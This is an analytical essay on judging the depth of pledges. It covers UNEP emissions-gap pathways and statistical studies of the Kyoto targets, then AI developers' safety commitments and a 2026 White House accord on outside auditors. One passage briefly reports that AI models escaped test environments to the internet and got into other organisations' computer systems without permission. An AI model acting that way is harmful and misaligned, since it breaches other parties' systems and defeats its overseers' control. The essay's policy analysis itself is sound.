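### When the goal's pathway moves

To compare a pledge with a temperature goal, analysts need a pathway for how much the world may emit in a given year. These pathways go out of date, as BAU forecasts do, even though the 1.5°C figure has not changed since 2015.

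Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates an "emissions gap", the difference between global emissions if governments keep their pledges and emissions on a pathway that meets the climate goal. In October 2026, it replaced its 1.5°C pathway. The old one assumed that the world would start making deep cuts in 2020 and that warming would exceed 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C. The cuts did not happen, and UNEP has now concluded that the overshoot can't be kept that small. In the new pathway, which starts from 2025, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

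According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's copy of UNEP's executive summary, global emissions in 2035 will be 16 Gt above the new pathway if governments carry out all their pledges, including the conditional ones. The gap would have been 25 Gt against the old pathway. The percentages in the summary roughly support the 16 Gt figure. Emissions were 58.4 Gt in 2025, the pledges would cut them by up to 15%, and the new pathway requires a 45% cut, which makes a gap of about 17.5 Gt.

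The gap is 9 Gt smaller because UNEP changed its benchmark. PBL had found the same effect in June. It estimated the gap for unconditional pledges at 28–29 Gt when measured against the older scenarios in the IPCC's collection, and at 16 Gt against a newer scenario that starts in 2025 and allows a larger overshoot. For 2°C, the gap fell from 14–15 Gt to 10 Gt.

The gap is smaller because the world emitted too much between 2020 and 2025, and the new pathway allows higher emissions in 2035 as a result. This pathway is harder to follow. Global emissions would have to fall by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0% a year under UNEP's earlier benchmark, which started in 2019. The world would also have to remove about 320 Gt of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is not sure that this is possible.

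UNEP had good reason to change the pathway, since one that begins with cuts in 2020 is no use for planning in 2026. But the change creates the same problem as updating a BAU baseline: if the pathway restarts from the latest emissions every few years, governments that delay will always face a more lenient test for any given year. UNEP compares the pledges with both pathways, so readers can see how much of the change in results comes from the new pathway.

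Other analysts have not all updated their benchmarks at the same time. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) called for a cut of 55% from the 2019 level by 2035. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections*, that edition also contained a scenario with rapid action from 2025, which required a 46% cut. PBL's newer scenario requires 37%. Six days after UNEP published its new pathway, a separate UN climate report still compared the pledges with a cut of roughly 60%, according to Geo News (2026). That is close to the 59% in the older IPCC scenarios.

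The Climate Action Tracker's 2021 method defined a 1.5°C pathway as one in which warming exceeds 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C. UNEP now considers all such pathways no longer possible for the world as a whole, but an individual country could still earn the top rating under that definition.

Even the new pathway is the middle of a wide range. UNEP puts the required cut by 2035 at 30% to 60% below the 2025 level. The pledges amount to a 15% cut, so the gap could be between 9 Gt and 26 Gt. This spread among the new scenarios is wider than the change that resulted from UNEP's switch to them.

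## Statistical estimates of what the Kyoto targets changed

Once a target period is over, analysts can estimate what a country would have emitted without its target by looking at countries that had none. Kyoto suits this approach better than most climate agreements because it set binding targets only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it.

The simplest method compares how emissions changed in countries with and without Kyoto targets. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) found that, across 40 countries, carbon dioxide emissions per person grew between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 by an average of 4% in countries with targets and 20% in the rest. Economists call this gap of 16 percentage points a difference-in-differences estimate. It measures the effect of the targets only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same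 trend. That is hard to believe when one group is mostly European and the other includes China, India and Indonesia, and the rest of the research is largely an attempt to find a fairer comparison.

### Building a synthetic country

One such attempt, the synthetic control method, compares each country with a weighted mixture of countries that had no target. The researcher chooses the weights so that the mixture's emissions match the country's own as closely as possible in the years before the target. In this invented example, an equal mixture of countries A and B matches perfectly:

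| Year | Country with a target | Country A | Country B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 110 | 98 | 104 |
| 3 (last year before the target) | 108 | 120 | 96 | 108 |
| 4 | 110 | 130 | 94 | 112 |
| 5 | 109 | 140 | 92 | 116 |

Neither A nor B resembles the country on its own. In year 5 the country emits 109 and its synthetic twin 116, so the estimated effect is a cut of 7, or 6%. In general,

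estimated effect = actual emissions − (w₁ × emissions of country 1 + w₂ × emissions of country 2 + …)

The weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. Researchers also usually match the mixture on income, economic growth and similar characteristics. They measure these before the target begins, because a climate policy might change them afterwards.

Even a country with no target will diverge from its synthetic twin, so the researcher needs to know how large a gap can arise by chance. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure on each comparison country as a placebo, as if it had also received a target. If the real case has a larger gap than all 19 placebos, relative to how closely each country matched its twin beforehand, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20, and researchers call the effect statistically significant.

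Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, applied the synthetic control method to Kyoto and found very little evidence that the targets reduced emissions in the major countries that had them. Their 2015 working paper of the same title covers 15 Western countries with data from 1980 to 2010. They built two synthetic versions of each country, one from middle- and high-income countries without targets and one from US states.

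In the version built from countries, for example, synthetic Canada is about 65% United States, 25% Malta and 5% Albania. Canada's actual emissions stayed within 3% of this version's through 2010. They ranged from 5% below to 13% above those of the version built from states. None of these gaps was significant.

Across the 15 countries, the version built from other countries showed no significant cut in any year, and the version built from states showed only one, of 12% in Belgium in 2005. Countries more often emitted significantly more than their mixtures of states, as Finland did in six years, Spain in five and Norway in four.

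### How small an effect could the test detect?

Finding no effect is informative only if the test would have detected a real one. Almer and Winkler checked this by applying the method to Poland after 1989, when the collapse of the Soviet bloc certainly reduced emissions. In the version that used other countries for comparison, the gap between Poland's emissions and those of its synthetic twin was not significant until 2000, when it reached 63%. A test that took eleven years to detect the collapse of Polish industry could easily miss a climate policy that cuts emissions by 7%. In the same version, Singapore made up about 60% of France's synthetic twin. France's emissions in 2010 exceeded the twin's by 55% of their starting level, and even that gap was not significant.

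The test is more sensitive with American states as the comparison, since the Polish gap was then significant from the first year, when it was only 12%. That makes the absence of a Kyoto effect more convincing, but the matches are odd. Synthetic Portugal is entirely Nevada, and synthetic Germany is 82% District of Columbia and 18% Ohio. The District's emissions may have followed Germany's for two decades without responding to later events as Germany's would. Several of the largest gaps in which countries emitted more than their synthetic versions appeared in 2009 and 2010, after a deep recession and cheap shale gas had reduced American emissions. These gaps probably reflect changes in the United States more than any effect of Kyoto. Almer and Winkler repeated the analysis without Delaware and Nevada, which had large weights in many of the mixtures, and still found almost no cuts.

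So the results are good evidence against a large effect in Western countries, but not against one of a few percent.

### Studies that found a reduction

Aichele and Felbermayr worried that governments might have accepted targets because they already expected their emissions to fall. They therefore looked for an "instrument", something that predicts whether a country took on a target but has no other connection to its emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. A government that likes multilateral institutions is more likely both to join the court and to accept a Kyoto target, and joining the court doesn't itself affect a country's emissions.

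Suppose emissions grow by 4 percentage points less in countries that join the court, and joining makes a Kyoto target 50 percentage points more likely. If the target is the only link between joining and emissions, it must reduce emissions growth by 4 / 0.5 = 8 percentage points. In the real data, joining the court made a target about 44 percentage points more likely. After allowing for economic growth and other differences, the researchers estimated that Kyoto targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7%.

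Court membership was a weak predictor once they allowed for other differences, so they also used the court membership of nearby countries and each country's earlier population growth. Population growth is a less convincing instrument because countries with fast-growing populations tend to be poorer and still industrialising, which affects emissions per person with or without a treaty.

Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, used matching instead. They estimated how likely each country was to take on a target, given its growth in output, population and emissions, and paired countries that had targets with similar ones that didn't. Across all 170 countries, having a target was associated with about 17% lower emissions. Matching reduced this to 10%, and further weighting reduced it to 7%, which they considered the most reliable figure. They also tried instrumental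 variables, including the court. These estimates showed a reduction of more than 20% for all countries and about 11% for high-income ones, though a statistical test cast doubt on the instruments in both cases.

Their evidence that the two groups were comparable is weaker than they suggest. They show that average emissions in high-income countries with and without targets moved in parallel until the early 1990s and then diverged. But governments agreed the targets in December 1997, and most ratified them in 2002, so the gap began to open before the targets existed. Their placebo test, on data from 1980 to 1994, shows that the countries with future targets did not already have lower emissions. It doesn't test whether emissions in those countries were already growing more slowly, which is the main concern.

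Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a generalised form of synthetic control to assess all the countries with targets together, and estimated that their emissions were about 7% below a "No-Kyoto" path. Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka (2020), in *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, combined matching with difference-in-differences and also found a reduction.

The newest study, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026), accounts for countries ratifying in different years. An ordinary analysis may compare Australia, which ratified in 2007, with New Zealand, which ratified in 2002. If New Zealand's cuts are still growing, Australia's will look too small. Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari instead predicted each country's emissions from data on countries that had not yet ratified. They estimated that Kyoto cut emissions by about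 9% and found no clear effect from the Doha Amendment, which set the targets for 2013–2020.

Nguyen and colleagues count a country as treated once it ratifies, even if it had no target. Their earliest examples are Fiji and the Maldives, and China counts from 2002. Most of the 197 countries in their data never had a Kyoto target, so the 9% can't measure the targets' effect, although the paper describes it that way.

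| Study | Countries and years | Method | Estimated effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | 40 countries, 1995–2007 | Instruments | 7% lower |
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | 170 countries, 1992–2009 | Matching | 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | 15 Western countries with targets, 1980–2010 | Synthetic control, one country at a time | Very little evidence of any |
| Maamoun | 153 countries, 1995–2012 | Synthetic control, all countries together | 7% lower |
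| Kim and colleagues | Industrialised countries and matches, 1997–2008 | Matching | Lower |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 197 countries, 1990–2020 | Comparison by year of ratification | 9% lower, for ratification |

Three of these studies arrive at 7%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso chose theirs from a wide range of results. Aichele and Felbermayr's data end in 2007, the year before emissions began to count towards the targets, so their 7% can only be an effect of governments preparing early.

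### Why the answers differ

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, identifies three obstacles to evaluating any treaty: countries choose whether to join, the treaty's effects spill over to countries outside it, and evaluations rely on country-level data. Isaksen studied European air pollution treaties, including the acid rain treaties that Helm and Sprinz had scored using expert estimates, but all three obstacles also apply to Kyoto.

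Aichele and Felbermayr could compare countries with Kyoto targets to only 13 countries without a target in effect, including Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. When they dropped China alone, the estimated cut fell from 7% to 5.4%. Better comparisons are scarce because Kyoto gave targets to nearly every rich country.

Kyoto also affected many of the comparison countries. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, rich countries could pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own targets. If these projects worked, they lowered emissions in the comparison group and made the effect of the targets look smaller. Researchers are still studying how well they worked. In *Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism for Emissions Reduction in Developing Economies*, Fernando and McWhinnie (2025) looked for differences in the mechanism's effect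 across developing countries. American states avoid this problem because the United States took no part in the mechanism.

**Former communist countries.** Almer and Winkler left these countries out, partly for lack of data and partly because they could meet their targets without any effort. They suspected that including them was at least partly responsible for the 7–10% cuts found in earlier studies. Aichele and Felbermayr's results support this. They still found a cut after dropping Germany, Poland, Romania and Slovakia, but they found no measurable effect on domestic emissions after dropping all eight former communist countries. The 7% estimate therefore depends on countries where there were other reasons for low emissions. Kyoto may still have reduced emissions in the West, since the smaller sample made a real effect harder to detect.

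The problem may be worse in Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso's data, which begin in 1992, when emissions in the former Soviet Union were still collapsing. Part of that collapse can look like an effect of the treaty in a comparison of the years before and after ratification.

An effect might begin in 1997, when governments agreed the targets, around 2002, when most ratified them, or in 2005, when the Protocol came into force. The choice of starting date explains only part of the disagreement between estimates. Almer and Winkler tried all three dates and found almost no effect each time, while Aichele and Felbermayr still found a cut of 6.3% when they started in 2005.

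Researchers can also estimate the dates of change from the data. *Change Point Estimation in Panel Data with Time-Varying Individual Effects* (2018) found that the relationship between countries' emissions and their energy use and income shifted in 1997, 2004 and 2007, and attributed all three shifts to Kyoto. That attribution is premature because the method dates the shifts without identifying their causes, and a financial crisis hit Asia in 1997 and another was beginning in 2007.

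Countries with targets can reduce their own emissions by importing goods they used to make. Aichele and Felbermayr also calculated carbon footprints, which add the emissions from making a country's imports and subtract those from making its exports. Kyoto targets did not reduce footprints. In the main estimate, footprints were almost 9% higher, but the result was only marginally significant. Net carbon imports, as a share of domestic emissions, rose by about 17 percentage points. The researchers concluded that factories had cut emissions, possibly by moving production, while consumers had not changed their habits.

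Production that moves to a comparison country also distorts the estimate. If a steelworks that emits 5 Mt moves from a country with a target to one without, emissions fall by 5 Mt in the first and rise by 5 Mt in the second. The gap between them widens by 10 Mt, although global emissions stay the same.

It is less certain that Kyoto caused the shift in trade. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) just before most governments ratified Kyoto, and rich countries would have bought more Chinese goods anyway. The researchers controlled for WTO membership and found similar results without China in the sample, but they could not observe how trade would have changed without China's export boom.

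Maamoun offers another explanation in the Climate Foresight interview *Yes, it was a success*. A government has little reason to cut emissions unless others do too, so Maamoun thinks researchers should judge Kyoto by its effect on the whole group. There is also a statistical reason to do so, since a 7% cut that is too small to distinguish from noise in each country may be detectable in the average of thirty. But Almer and Winkler also averaged their 15 countries, and found actual emissions slightly above the synthetic ones. Averaging may not have helped them much, because the same few comparison countries and states appear in most of their mixtures, so any error in those affects many results.

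Winkler thinks Kyoto's members met their overall target more by coincidence than by effort. In Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, he calls the goals too conservative and points out that even the studies that find an effect find a fairly small one. He and Maamoun agree that the Protocol was politically valuable as a step towards later agreements. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso have doubts about their own result because rich countries, many of which were tightening their climate policies anyway, might have made the same effort without the Protocol.

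Kyoto probably did not reduce emissions in the countries with targets by much more than 7%, and the evidence can't rule out that it had no effect.

### What the targets demanded and what they changed

These studies estimate how much emissions changed, while depth is how much change an agreement requires. In each of these invented cases, the country would have emitted 100 Mt without a pledge:

| Pledge | Limit (Mt) | Actual emissions (Mt) | Cut required | Cut achieved |
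|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and kept | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Deep and ignored | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Shallow and kept | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slack, but the government acts anyway | 110 | 93 | 0 | 7 |

Even a perfect statistical study would find no effect both when a government ignored a deep pledge and when it kept a shallow one. Under Kyoto, Canada was an example of the first. Its emissions were close to those of its synthetic control, and it was far short of its target when it withdrew. Russia was an example of the second, because its target required no cuts.

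To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to know whether the country kept its pledge. If a country emits 96 Mt under a limit of 100 Mt, and the pledge had no effect, it would have emitted 96 Mt anyway and the limit required no cut. Winkler's criticism of the goals follows this logic, and it is sound for the group as a whole if the targets had no effect. But if the targets reduced emissions by 7%, the country would otherwise have emitted about 103 Mt, so the limit required a cut of 3 Mt and the country cut more than it had to.

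The studies also measure only domestic emissions, so they may show no effect from a demanding target if the government met it by buying allowances or credits.

### No comparison group for Paris

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, so almost none are left to serve as controls in a synthetic Germany. The few that stayed out, such as Libya and Yemen, differ too much from Germany and have had wars. Comparing countries that have strict pledges with those that have lenient ones doesn't solve the problem, because governments write their own pledges. A government that expects its emissions to fall can promise a large cut, and the promise will seem to have caused the fall.

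According to the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025), Jiang and colleagues compared a forecast made with data from before the agreement with one made ten years later. The estimated chance of at least 3°C of warming fell from 26% to 9%, and the chance of staying below 2°C rose from 5% to 17%. In *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, the team's own account, the older forecast had a central estimate of 2.8°C. Part of the improvement may come from changes unrelated to the agreement, such as cheaper solar panels.

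By contrast, Pielke's *We'll Always Have Paris* examined how fast countries decarbonised between 2006 and 2023 and found no effect of the Paris Agreement in the global data. Decarbonisation sped up in 14 countries, but Pielke says the analysis can't establish why. Global decarbonisation might have slowed without the agreement, so a steady rate doesn't prove that it failed.

Analysts can still evaluate individual policies if some similar countries did not adopt them. *Orthogonalized Synthetic Controls* (2025) describes Andersson's study of transport in Sweden, which introduced a carbon tax and extended value-added tax to fuel from 1990. Andersson compared Sweden with a combination of other countries, excluding those that had made similar changes, and found that Sweden's transport emissions per person were on average 10.9% lower than in the comparison group through 2005. The study estimates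 the effect of the taxes, but it does not show whether a climate agreement led Sweden to adopt them. Sweden introduced its carbon tax years before it had a Kyoto target.

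## AI safety pledges: what a baseline test can measure

Companies that develop advanced AI models also make pledges, mostly about safety. A developer can promise to test its models before release when it already tests them, just as a government can promise to keep emissions below a level they were never going to reach. The selection argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also applies to these pledges, so a developer's good record of keeping commitments it chose for itself is weak evidence of effort.

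The baseline for an AI safety pledge is what the developer would have done without it. Most of the available evidence is instead about whether companies kept their pledges.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack the models to find faults. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

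Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The average was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met. OpenAI's 83% is 25 points out of 30. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They blamed many of the disagreements on vague wording, since the White House never defined terms such as protecting children. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection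 groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

These scores measure what companies have publicly shown about their conduct. A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, and companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights, so some of the 11 companies out of 16 that scored zero on weight security may have protected their weights. Secrecy is less likely to explain why eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because outsiders have to know about a reward for it to encourage reports.

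Wang and colleagues also give the average for weight security as 22.9% elsewhere in the paper. That can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five got more than two of the three points, because the average would then be at most 21%. The 17% figure fits the rest of their results.

### Why a high score doesn't show depth

Some points required no extra effort from the companies. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they make no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which a company selling a model wants to advertise anyway. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up.

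Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September averaged under 45%. The September group had slightly less time to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the highest-scoring companies may have had to change least.

In this invented example, two developers make a pledge that covers 30 practices:

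| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Practices it would have followed anyway | 24 | 6 |
| Practices it follows after the pledge | 25 | 12 |
| Score | 83% | 40% |
| Change the pledge required | 6 | 24 |
| Change it made | 1 | 6 |

Developer B broke more of its pledge than Developer A did, but it also changed six times as much. A compliance score uses only the second row of the table, while depth depends on the first. Scoring the companies in early 2023 would have given a starting point, but it would not have shown which practices they were about to adopt for reasons other than their pledges.

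Wang and colleagues can't tell from their scores whether a commitment changed what a company did. They recommend that companies report after about six months on what they have done to meet each commitment, and make clear whether they would have acted differently without it.

Journalists raised the same doubt about the next set of White House pledges as soon as companies signed it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had already promised to. The reporters did not list which company was already doing what, so an analyst has to examine each promise separately to find out how much it requires.

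### A promise to hire outside auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows its text closely. The companies promised four layers of protection for frontier models, the most capable in existence: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check this independently, and a board committee to oversee everyone else.

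A company that helps write a pledge can choose easy terms. In *‘This is a start’*, a report for the technology site The Next Web, Stan (2026) cites accounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. It had no deadlines or penalties.

The deadlines came on 3 December. The White House said that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring how safe a model is differs from checking whether a company's controls work, which was the job in the September text. The December statement also drops the September text's option of using an "evaluator" instead of an auditor.

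Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Read literally, the December promise to hire auditors requires only a signed contract. The companies have also given themselves until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so they can hire auditors a month before those standards exist.

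### The clause against four baselines

**Practice at signing.** An analyst could start by assuming that each company would have carried on as it was on 29 September. Some outside scrutiny already existed. Wang and colleagues do not include outside red-teaming among the five points that OpenAI missed, so OpenAI had shown by the end of 2024 that outsiders tested its models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models directly.

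If an evaluator who tests models is enough to satisfy the clause, it requires nothing new of OpenAI and probably little of Anthropic. If the auditor has to examine the company's own controls, these arrangements don't count, because testing a model doesn't show whether the company applies its controls. The September text supports the stricter reading, because it describes an assessment of controls, monitoring and detection. To settle how much the clause requires on that reading, the six companies would have to publish the dates and scope of the contracts they held when they signed. The least evidence is available for xAI, which was not one of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored.

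Companies have promised outside scrutiny since at least July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* includes security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains the same promise of internal and external testing from a second group, which included Nvidia. Five of the accord's six companies had therefore promised some outside testing three years before the accord. Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology.

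Events in 2026 also gave the companies their own reasons to bring in outsiders. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. A company that has just had to explain such a failure may want an independent auditor to reassure its customers. Measured against a rising trend, the clause looks shallow, but two sets of promises and a few months of incidents are weak evidence of a trend, and a record of promises doesn't show what the companies did.

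In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A current-policies baseline has to include this law. For a company the law covers, the accord can bring audits forward by a year or more, but it should not be credited with audits in 2028 and later. A baseline dated before July 2026 would omit the law and make the accord's audit clause look much more ambitious.

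Even the extra year is uncertain. A developer could keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December 2026, but agree on a slow timetable and receive the first report in 2028, when the law would have required one anyway. The comparison also assumes that the law will still be in force in 2028 and that its audits will cover roughly the same things as the accord's.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Based on past conduct, the two companies are a reasonable comparison group. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 73%, close to Google's 77%, and Amazon 67%, the same as Meta.

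Suppose all six signatories hire auditors by the deadline and the two non-signatories, Microsoft and Amazon, don't. If two of the eight companies had failed to hire at random, the chance that both were the non-signatories would be 1 in 28. That is statistically significant by the usual convention, but it would not prove that the accord caused the difference, because companies already planning to hire an auditor had more reason to sign. If Microsoft and Amazon also hire auditors, it would be just as doubtful to conclude that the accord had no effect. They may have planned to hire auditors all along, or they may have copied their competitors because customers had started to expect it.

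| Baseline | Evidence an analyst can get | What the clause appears to require |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at signing | Published tests and agreements, but few details of contracts | Nothing new to a whole new audit, depending on what counts as one |
| Earlier trend | The 2023 pledges and the incidents of 2026 | Probably little |
| Laws already enacted | The Illinois law and its start date | Audits a year or more earlier, if auditors work promptly |
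| Developers that did not sign | Whatever Microsoft and Amazon announce after the deadline | Unknown until then, and doubtful afterwards |

The law is the easiest of the four to document, because anyone can read it. The largest disagreement is over the meaning of "auditor", which no baseline can settle. The clause could bring forward a useful check on some companies by about a year. There is no good evidence that it requires more, and on a loose reading it requires nothing of at least one signatory.

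### Where the analogy with emissions fails

Analysts can add up cuts in different gases and countries because they measure them all in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. AI safety commitments have no common unit for comparing an outside audit with background checks on staff. Combining them into a score obscures this problem but doesn't solve it. Wang and colleagues divided the commitment on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on the security of model weights into three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much in a company's total. This happened because the commitments listed more things to report, not because anyone decided that reporting was twice as important.

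Analysts can sometimes find a unit that works for one clause of a pledge. For example, they can sensibly measure how much earlier an audit takes place in months, and use that to compare companies that made the same promise. But months can't be added to or compared with an improvement in security.

Secrecy makes it harder to establish a baseline than to check compliance. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, even if its government publishes nothing. They have no similar way to find out who could copy a company's model weights in 2026. A company that wants credit for keeping a promise can publish evidence later, but evidence of what it did before the promise may disappear. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers deep.

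There are also too few AI developers for most of the statistical methods that researchers used on Kyoto. Six companies signed the accord, and they compete for the same customers and watch each other closely. A weighted average of Microsoft and Amazon would be a poor synthetic control for Anthropic. Detailed histories of individual companies are therefore likely to be more informative than averages.

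The hardest difference to deal with is how quickly AI models change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whenever a country emits it, but a fixed safety practice can lose value within a year. Suppose a developer spends two weeks testing each model and promises to continue. If its next model can do far more, two weeks of testing will cover a smaller part of what could go wrong. Without any pledge, the developer might have tested that model for a month to avoid releasing an embarrassing product. In that case the promise is slack, because it requires less than the developer would have done anyway, even though it matched the developer's practice at signing.

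A voluntary pledge may also affect which laws governments pass. If politicians cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, the counterfactual includes the law they would otherwise have passed, and companies could end up doing less than they would have without the pledge. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but Rugaber and colleagues report an objection to the accord based partly on this possibility. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. If he is right, measuring a voluntary pledge more carefully will not help much.

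In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed in the *Financial Times* an expert body modelled on the IPCC to tell governments what AI systems can do and predict what is coming. Such a body could also supply baselines written independently of developers, as Crespo Cuaresma's proposed watchdog would do for emissions. However, the IPCC reviews published research, and much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies. An AI panel would need access to that evidence to make much better forecasts than anyone else.

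### Promises that wait for a threshold

An if-then commitment takes effect only when a model reaches a stated level of capability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until its safeguards pass a specified test. Companies usually set such thresholds in documents called frontier frameworks. According to Wang and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes these frameworks as the core of the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

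A commitment of this kind may require nothing today and a great deal next year. Its expected depth depends on two estimates:

expected depth = chance of reaching the threshold × (delay required − delay expected anyway)

Suppose the safeguards would take six months to build, and the developer would have held the model back for two months even without the commitment. The commitment then adds four months of delay if a model reaches the threshold. If there is a 10% chance of that happening within three years, the expected depth over that period is 0.4 months. If the chance is 75%, it is three months. This difference comes entirely from the forecast of AI progress, since the text of the commitment is the same in both cases.

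The delay expected without the pledge is harder to estimate. An analyst can look up how a developer treated its earlier models, but not how it would treat a model more dangerous than any it has built. Competition might push the developer to release the model at once, or fear of causing a disaster, or of paying for one, might make it wait longer than it had promised.

A threshold far beyond any expected model is much like surplus allowances, because the developer can keep its promise without effort while appearing to have accepted a constraint. Both kinds of slack can disappear if the forecast is wrong. Russia's Kyoto target would have required cuts if its economy had boomed, and a distant threshold will require safeguards if AI progresses faster than the developer expected.

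But a developer can't sell the slack in its commitment, as a country could sell surplus allowances. A company can't buy the right to release a dangerous model from another company whose models are harmless. The closest equivalent is that a developer might use an undemanding commitment to argue against regulation. The slack can also disappear much faster. Russia still had surplus allowances two decades after its industry collapsed, while a developer might cross a threshold that once looked remote after a few new models.

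A threshold that no model has reached may also be appropriate, if models below it can't cause the harm in question. An emissions target that requires no cut is different, because the emissions it allows are already warming the climate. The comparison with hot air is fair when models become dangerous before they reach the threshold. If a model can already help a skilled attacker, but the commitment applies only to models that can carry out the whole attack alone, the commitment leaves a real risk unaddressed. A baseline can't show whether the threshold is low enough, which is a question of adequacy.

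The 2023 commitments show how much the choice of threshold matters. The July version applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, which it illustrated with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could release several better versions before the promises covered any of them. If "current" meant the frontier on the day of each release, the promises would never have applied to a company that never took the lead. In September, the White House changed the wording for the new signatories to models more powerful than the company's own best, which would cover almost every new flagship model.

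A developer that sets its own threshold can usually change it. If it raises the threshold as its models approach it, it weakens its pledge in the same way as a government that raises its BAU forecast and keeps the same percentage cut. The developer may have a good reason, such as new evidence that models at the old threshold are harmless. It should then publish that evidence and state what the old threshold would have required, so that outsiders can see how much it has weakened the pledge.

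### A procedure for testing a pledge

An analyst can test a pledge despite these difficulties if they collect the evidence early and do not expect a single number.

1. Write down what would count as keeping the pledge. For the auditor clause, this means deciding whether an evaluator who only tests models qualifies, and whether the deadline applies to the contract or to the first report.
2. Choose a date for the baseline, record each developer's practice on that date and then leave the record alone. The date should come before companies could have started preparing for the pledge. By Stan's account, the idea for the accord came out of a state dinner the week before the signing, so a record from early September 2026 would do.
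3. State the assumptions. These include which laws will be in force, which plans the developer had already approved, and how capable its models are likely to become.
4. Compare the pledge with several baselines and report all the results, including any under which the pledge requires nothing. If new information makes a baseline obsolete, publish the revised version beside the frozen one.
5. Report compliance, depth and adequacy separately, and don't average them.

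In a hypothetical example, a developer had no outside audit of its controls when it signed the accord, but its board had approved one in August 2026 for the end of June 2027. The developer hired an auditor on 18 December 2026, and the auditor started work immediately.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
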